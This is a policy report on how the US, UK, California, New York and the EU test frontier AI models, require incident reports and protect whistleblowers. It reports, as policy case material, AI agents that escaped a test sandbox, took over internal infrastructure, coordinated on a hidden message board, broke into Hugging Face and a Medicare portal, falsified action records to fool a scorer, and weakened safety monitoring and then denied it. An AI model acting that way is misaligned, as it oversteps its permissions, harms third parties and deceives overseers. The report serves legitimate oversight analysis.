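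Governments can measure for themselves how quickly released models are improving, and AISI already does so for cyber tasks. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, linked Burnham's remarks on self-improvement to AISI's finding that the length of task models can complete was doubling in less and less time. That finding is good evidence that models are improving quickly. It does not show whether AI contributed to the improvement, because the trend would look the same if people had made all the discoveries.

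AISI could also give released models real research problems, such as making a training program run faster or finding the mistake in a failed experiment. If a model can't do such work even with a large budget, its developer is unlikely to be using it to replace researchers. If it can, AISI would know that automation is possible, but not how much of its research the company has automated.

The delay before release limits all of these checks. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for four months before selling it, and progress is running at twice the old pace. At release, the company's best internal model could be ahead of the one on sale by what used to be eight months of progress. If the pace doubled again and the delay stayed the same, the hidden lead would grow to sixteen months. Without evaluators inside the company or figures from its managers, a government would be testing a model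 that the company's researchers had long since stopped using.

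## Access to models by agreement in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain rely on voluntary agreements with developers to test new models before release. Neither country has a law that requires developers to submit new models for government testing before release.

### The American agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following year. The companies agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company.

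On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre can evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterwards and do research with the companies. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, because testers cannot easily tell whether a model that refuses a dangerous request could have carried it out.

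The agreements also allow CAISI to test models in classified settings. NIST says only that its tests cover abilities and risks that matter for national security, and does not list the classified tests. One reason to test in these settings is that the correct answer to some questions, such as those about weapon design, may be secret, so testers can grade the model's answers only where they are allowed to handle secrets.

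Many of the people who know such answers work in other agencies. CAISI brings them together in the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts on AI and national security. Evaluators from across government may join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. Their participation also helps with warning, because an agency is more likely to believe that a model did something dangerous if its own expert saw it happen.

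### What CAISI has published and what it can afford

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's announcement of that total does not list the models or the results, but a few results are public. In late 2024 CAISI's predecessor and AISI published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and CAISI has since reported on Chinese models. But according to ABC News, CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

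Officials can still learn of a danger from a secret result, but outsiders can't tell whether any of the 40 evaluations led a company to delay or change a model. A hospital also can't prepare for a danger it hasn't heard about. When AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations the same day.

NIST used the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation in its May announcement. FedScoop has since used the acronym CAISSI, which may reflect the administration's preference for calling AI "Super Intelligence".

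Figures for the centre's budget vary with what they include. NIST put it at $11.0 million and planned to raise it to $28.0 million in the 2027 fiscal year. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank known as IFP, put the operating budget at $15 million in May. In January, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported.

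Its current staff count does not seem to be public, but IFP's recommendation of 184 people and $84 million a year allows a rough guess. That is about $457,000 per person, including costs such as computing. At that rate, $11 million to $15 million would pay for 24 to 33 people, and $28 million for about 61. The real number could be higher if other agencies lend staff.

### The executive order of June 2026

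A month after CAISI signed its new agreements, Trump created a second route for testing and gave CAISI a minor part in it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, puts the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber agency CISA in charge and requires them only to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a draft from May did not include the commerce secretary even among the officials to be consulted.

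Under the order, the agencies develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The developer's participation is voluntary throughout, and the order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

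Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, but the Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could miss dangers if major developers stayed out, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short. The definition is already narrow in that it depends only on cyber ability, so a model that could do most of a company's research but was no better at hacking than its predecessor would not qualify.

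Companies may feel less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. Also in June, the government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. Jones (2026) writes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the Commerce Department was concerned that users could get round the models' safeguards. Companies that have seen this happen to a competitor have a good reason to cooperate with government testers.

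### Anthropic withholds a model from Britain

AISI's access is also voluntary and depends on companies in another country. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, for testing before release, although it had given access to similar American organisations. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the model launched on 1 September with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. Jones reports that Anthropic had never bypassed AISI before.

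Anthropic had said at the launch that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of US organisations". It said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. In these statements, Anthropic did not explain why it had treated a government tester like any other foreign customer.

The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the House of Commons on 9 September. Burnham agreed that AI "poses risks to our national security" and added that it could also help keep people safer. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* also reports that the Cabinet Office said AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. Neither Burnham nor the Cabinet Office said in their answers whether AISI would get Mythos 5.1.

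Two weeks later, on 24 September, Politico gave a fuller explanation, reporting that the White House's cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Asked for the reason, a senior American official began, "Because they're American companies". The official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models.

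The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, which is consistent with the policy if American testers had already finished testing it.

Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the news raised fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access after all, and said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure it. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

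Nearly six weeks passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's announcement. Britain lost less cyber testing in that time than it otherwise would have, because AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests until about 1 October. But AISI could still have tested the model's behaviour in a simulation, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. It had a particular reason to do so, because Mythos 5 had accounted for most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's July incident.

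The order of testing could matter again. If the American review takes the full 30 days and AISI has to wait for it to finish, AISI will receive the model on the same day as trusted partners. Any earlier warning to British ministers would have to come from the American government.

### Why a test before release comes late

Even guaranteed access before release would come late for some dangers, because companies use models internally first. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for 120 days before giving it to trusted partners, and government testers need 21 days to produce a result. Under these assumptions, the table compares the 30 days in the June order with the 90 days in the May draft and the 14 days that some people in the industry wanted, according to BGR.

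| Government access begins | Internal use before access | Internal use before a result | Time left before partners get the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days before partners | 30 days | 51 days | 69 days |
| 30 days before partners | 90 days | 111 days | 9 days |
| 14 days before partners | 106 days | 127 days | 7 days too late |

For an attack by a customer, the last column matters most. Thirty days is just enough in that case, and there may be more time before the general public can use the model. For self-improvement or misbehaviour inside the company, the third column matters most, because by the time the government gets its first result, the model has already been working for 111 days and may have helped to design its successor.

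The government may not get access this way to models that a company never plans to release, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The June order lets a developer ask whether a model still under development counts as covered, which could involve the government earlier, but only if the developer asks.

### The White House accord

Outside auditors could see internal models much earlier. On 29 September, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) agreed to hire such auditors. "Super Intelligence" in the title means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

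According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This summary is fair, since each company chooses its own auditor and its own board reviews whether it has complied.

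The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
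- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches.

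However, the commitments of 3 December do not require auditors to report anything to the government, and they set no date for finishing an audit. An auditor who found agents using a hidden message board could tell the company, which could then decide whether to tell anyone else. The government can check that a company has an auditor, but it may not learn what the auditor finds. The task force would be a suitable recipient for auditors' reports because its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence.

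The accord and the testing agreements also cover different companies. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, but NIST had not announced a testing agreement with either company by May. Some of this could change if the commitments become compulsory, which the White House was considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

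### Proposals to go further

IFP considers $84 million a year and 184 staff the minimum for CAISI. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, recommends $50 million to $100 million. IFP considers independence more important than size, and wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet. It also wants CAISI to place its own staff inside frontier companies, where they could follow major research projects, internal deployments and how managers handle risk.

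This would deal directly with the delay before release. Placing five people in each of the six companies that signed the accord would take 30 people, about a sixth of the staff IFP proposes but perhaps as many as CAISI can afford now. IFP also wants CAISI to fund some of the companies' safety work, which could create a conflict of interest, because an office that has paid for a safety programme may be slow to report that the programme is failing.

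IFP would also make the Commerce Department the lead agency on frontier AI, with CAISI as the centre of expertise. The June order instead gives the most important decision to the NSA, which is a sensible choice for judging cyberattacks but a less obvious one for judging how much of a company's research is done by AI.

As a less demanding step, IFP suggests that companies publish how much better their internal models are than the ones they sell. This would show how far tests of released models lag behind what the companies' internal models can do. But IFP does not want the law to require this, and a company with a large undisclosed gap would have the strongest reason to refuse.

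Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, is more concerned with what happens after someone notices a warning sign. Writing in the Oman Observer, she proposes a weekly AI risks council of technical leaders from the companies and the government's top intelligence and security officials. They would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign and open-weight models, and consider the most dangerous plausible explanation. The council would send a weekly classified assessment to one senior White House official, who could order more tests, call an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

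Easterly says the council would need no new agency or law. Her model is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which she set up at CISA to bring competing companies together with government. Naming one official to receive the assessment is the best part of the plan, because it guards against a failure like the one in Korea in 1950.

The council could discuss only what its members knew, so OpenAI's leaders probably would not have raised the agents' message board in early July. A weekly search for the most dangerous explanation would also produce many false alarms, and an official who received 52 alarming assessments a year might stop reading them carefully. The assessors would need to state how likely each explanation was, as well as how bad it would be if true.

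In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes a law that would require frontier developers to have risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The waiting period is the most useful part of the plan for warning about self-improvement. If testers started on the first day of a 60-day wait and took 21 days, the government would have 39 days to respond before the model did any self-improvement research. Under the 30-day window in the earlier example, the model could have been doing that research for 111 days. But the company would lose up to three months with each much stronger model, which is as long as the whole American lead over China by some estimates.

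Anthropic has since delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay helps protect people from misuse of the model. But unless Anthropic also limits internal use, a later release gives its researchers more time with a model that nobody outside the company can examine.

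Burnham's principle of independent checks doesn't specify how they would be carried out. The Prime Minister's Office offers AISI's help with evaluating models, and says the institute will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Britain can't enforce such checks on its own because the leading developers are mostly American. The dispute over Mythos 5.1 showed how quickly Britain's access to models can change.

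| Proposal | Who would examine the developer's work | When | Who would hear the result | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's larger CAISI | Government staff inside the company | During development | A senior White House or cabinet-level official | Money from Congress and the companies' cooperation |
| Easterly's council | Company leaders and officials, from what each brings | Every week | One senior White House official | No new law or agency |
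| Amodei's plan | Evaluators inside the company and outside testers | Before a much stronger model helps to build the next | The government, which could block training | A new law |
| Burnham's principle | Independent experts, with help from AISI | Not yet specified | Governments and the public would learn of the risks | International agreement |

The plans would work better together. Evaluators inside a company could collect warning signs that its leaders had missed and report them to Easterly's council.

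### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when regulation ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, often by making it harder for competitors to enter the market. The charge has some force, because Anthropic can afford evaluators, audits and lawyers much more easily than a small company, and its experience would give it great influence over how a regulator wrote the rules.

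One reply is that the plan is for frontier developers, so a start-up would not face most of the burdens until it had caught up. Another is that a waiting period would most hurt the company whose models are improving fastest, which may well be Anthropic. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which makes it less likely that the idea serves Anthropic alone. But their support won't reassure anyone who suspects that all the leading companies would benefit from slower competition.

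IFP's test for its own recommendations is that they must not create a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. This is a good test, and some of the proposals here carry more of this risk than others. Officials with the power to block training could keep a competitor out of the market if they misused it or listened too closely to the largest companies. Giving government staff access to the records of internal deployments does not carry this risk. Congress could therefore require that access, and require auditors to report serious findings, without creating a licence for new models.

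## Incident-reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents, and the authorities can fine large developers that fail to do so. California's law, SB 53, was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

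### What each law requires

The details for California come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Those for New York's RAISE Act come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the version passed in 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report incidents "without undue delay", and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the deadlines in days.

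| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Reportable event | "Critical safety incident" | The same definition | "Serious incident", including serious harm to health, property or critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
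| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
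| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

California and New York also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

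A critical safety incident is any one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. This means a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
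- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior" does not count.

Only the fourth can be reported before anyone is hurt, because the first three require harm to have already happened.

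For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million in the EU and about €1 million in California. California and New York fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of frontier models must still report incidents, but neither state's law sets a fine for failing to do so.

The EU code is voluntary, and developers can use other means to show that they comply with the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. OpenAI has signed it. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, which gives developers some freedom to decide what to report.

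Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have done so. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at challenging state AI laws. The order does not itself override them, and a challenge would need further action by an agency or a court, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. In late October 2026 New York's law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026).

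### Where the reports go

Neither California nor New York has to pass incident reports to a national security agency. California may send them to the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York may send them to other government bodies. The EU rules do not require the AI Office to inform intelligence services.

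This means that if a developer told California about an agent that could break into well-defended networks, the NSA might hear about it only if a state official recognised its importance. California's law also does not list foreign governments as recipients, so a report about the Medicare breach might never have reached Australia.

Both states can let developers report under an equivalent federal rule instead, if one is made. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California would not, so it could lose direct access to information about companies based there.

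Britain has no comparable law for AI developers. An organisation that suffers a breach of personal data usually has to tell the Information Commissioner within 72 hours, but that duty falls on the breached organisation and depends on what data was taken. Burnham's principle that developers should tell governments about risks and incidents would go further, but it is not yet law.

### Models that have not been released

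The state laws cover a model from the start of its training, so an incident inside the company can be reportable. California also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York has the same rule, except that its new office must approve any schedule other than the three-month one.

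These summaries are the most useful part of the state laws for early warning, because they can describe a model that no outside tester has seen. But companies summarise their own assessments, and only every three months. The roughly 46 days between when OpenAI first noticed the agents' message board and the Hugging Face break-in could have fallen between two summaries. Even a summary due in that period might have left out the message board, because OpenAI's leaders had missed its importance.

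The summaries also give limited information about self-improvement. They concern mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, so a company does not have to state how much of its research is led by AI or how fast its internal models are improving. California may still receive some of this information from a company such as Anthropic, which covers automated research in its own risk assessments.

California must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Its law lets the state share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the federal government but does not mention these summaries. New York's law explicitly allows its office to share them, which makes New York's summaries more useful to a national government.

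In the EU, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. Those who sign the code also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks before putting it on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The notification can reveal early that a powerful model is coming, but the risk report may arrive after months of internal use.

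### The two breaches under each law

The table applies each law to both breaches, using the date OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face and the latest date it could have documented the Medicare breach. The table treats New York's law as if it had been in force. Each deadline is the date notice would have been due if the breach had qualified.

| Breach | Law | Did it meet the definition? | Clock starts (2026) | Notice due |
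|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | California | Probably not; the state said no | 20 July | 4 August |
| Hugging Face | New York | Probably not | 20 July | 23 July |
| Hugging Face | EU code | Probably, if the Act covers the models involved | 20 July | 25 July |
| Medicare | California | No | By 12 August | By 27 August |
| Medicare | New York | No | By 12 August | By 15 August |
| Medicare | EU code | Uncertain | By 12 August | By 17 August |

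OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The deadlines would have made more difference in the Medicare case, where OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 14 days after the latest Californian deadline and 26 days after New York's.

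Nobody died or was injured in either breach, and there is no sign of billion-dollar damage, so whether either was reportable under the state laws depends on whether it involved deception. California's law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, was designed to measure whether a model could exploit software flaws, so KQED read the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of test.

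Lawyers could still disagree about whether the agents deceived OpenAI. The agents falsified records of their actions, which supports the case for reporting, but they apparently did so to fool an automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI could also argue that the attack did not show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe. The state could reply that hundreds of agents escaped their limits and together attacked another company, which is a small version of what the law is meant to prevent.

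One of the cases that OpenAI disclosed in October is a stronger candidate for a report. An agent weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine work and then falsely denied it, which looks much more like deceiving a developer to get round its monitoring. It is still debatable whether the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

In Europe, the main doubt is whether the Act covers the models. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also released to customers, so the case for reporting rests mainly on that model. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, notes that the code's duty to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure applies even when a developer only reasonably suspects that its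 model was the cause. If the agents had seriously disrupted a hospital or power grid, OpenAI could not have waited until it was certain before reporting.

The Medicare case is weaker under EU rules because the agent worked inside OpenAI and the victim was in Australia. The agent also read server files but, as far as OpenAI could find, no patient records, so lawyers could disagree about whether the breach was "serious".

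The date a reporting deadline starts from could matter more than its length. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders identified the agents' message board on Artifactory. If this discovery had been reportable, New York's 72-hour deadline would have ended on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. California's 15-day deadline would have ended on 12 July, the day after the break-in began. A short deadline could have given warning, but only if the definition of a reportable incident included the escape from the test environment as well as the damage that followed.

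### What has become public

The public cannot tell how many critical safety incidents companies have reported to California. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state's first annual summary, with company names removed, is not due until 2027. New York's summaries are due starting in 2028. Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank, but it also prevents possible victims from seeing the reports.

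SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and an early dispute over the law concerned this requirement rather than an incident. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber risk, Fortune reported. OpenAI disputed this, saying the safeguards were required only if the model could also work by itself for long periods. The dispute shows a weakness of the law, because the state will judge developers by rules they wrote themselves.

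After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and had subpoenaed the company by early October.

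Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, describes claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, but none that OpenAI failed to file an incident report. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and told affected organisations. It also said that every major AI company had found the same problem.

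OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions, but the difference suggests that the state learned more by questioning the company than it could have from public disclosures. The public learned the larger number only through a lawsuit, four months after the attack.

### Employees who report danger

Employees may know about a danger before their company reports it. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to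 anyone who uses it.

The protection is strong for the employees it covers. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people covered. An engineer who comes across a hidden message board while maintaining servers may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a suspected violation of the law, but it is less clear whether they would be protected for reporting an alarming event that breaks no law.

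The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows a possible limit to California's protection. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communication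 with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company can have a real rule about confidential information and enforce it against people who thought they were doing their jobs. Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had allowed them to share.

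The researchers may well have been "covered employees", given their work. But SB 53 does not list METR among the recipients of protected disclosures, so it probably would not have protected a conversation with METR's staff, however serious the danger, though it could have protected a complaint to a manager or the attorney general. This gap is serious because outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. California could close it by protecting disclosures to evaluators who already have access from the company.

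### How much developers should report

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still thought it was strong but did not consider the work finished.

An earlier bill of his, SB 1047, would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of very serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The Hugging Face attack would have been much more likely to qualify under that wording. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 for other reasons, including its focus on only the largest models.

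*Trust but Verify*, a report on SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), recommends ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and treats sorting the reports as a separate problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries and counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. Under that approach, an agent's failed attempt to break out could be worth reporting.

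A vague definition can also cause years of delay. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) cites the 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

Broad reporting rules could overwhelm agencies if they covered automatic alerts, but this is much less likely if they covered only confirmed incidents. Ten people spending ten minutes on each record would need about a year to read the roughly 100,000 that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged. If six companies each reported 80 confirmed cases a year, an agency would receive about nine a week, few enough for a small team to read them all and follow up on the worst.

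A workable rule would cover any confirmed case in which an agent enters a system without permission or disables monitoring, even if it causes no harm. Both breaches would have qualified, as would the agents' takeover of Artifactory, which OpenAI discovered on 5 July. With a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the takeover to the government by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face. That would have given officials enough time to call the company and ask it to stop its tests, if any of them had the expertise to understand the report.

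Such a rule might lead companies to search their records less thoroughly, since they can't report what they haven't found. Bonta's lawsuit could strengthen that incentive, because it uses the number of incidents OpenAI disclosed to his office. The European Commission has tried to reassure developers that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A state could go further by reducing the fine for incidents that a company finds and reports promptly, while keeping the full penalty for hiding them.

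California is also considering checks that don't depend on companies' reports. On 18 November the state published recommendations for wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and powers to shut down models in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Independent testers could search for incidents that a company has missed or prefers not to find. Most of these proposals would need new legislation. New York's office could act sooner on reporting, because the RAISE Act already lets it consider adding requirements by regulation.

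## Watching Chinese AI developers

The United States and its allies can learn little about developers in Hangzhou or Beijing through reporting laws and testing agreements. But DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, three leading Chinese developers, publish the weights of many of their models, so CAISI and AISI can test those models after release. To learn about a model before its release, these governments depend on information from chip sales, satellite images and spies.

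### CAISI's published tests

President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, describes the first of these evaluations. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

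In December, CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 74%. On a mathematics competition, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93%, slightly ahead of GPT-5. How far a Chinese model lags behind therefore depends a great deal on the subject.

CAISI (2026) nevertheless estimated the lag as a single figure when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converted ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points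 triples the odds of solving a task.

V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task about 12.5 times as good, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI estimated the lag by looking for the date when American models had been at V4 Pro's level. The closest match was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

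DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included tasks that had never been public, so developers couldn't have trained on them. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores, which makes a fault in its test set-up unlikely.

One weakness of this method is that an average can hide large differences between skills. V4 Pro was close to the American models in mathematics but solved only 32% of CAISI's hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. The 32% is also less certain, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the puzzles. A government worried about cyberattacks should look at the gap in hacking scores rather than the average.

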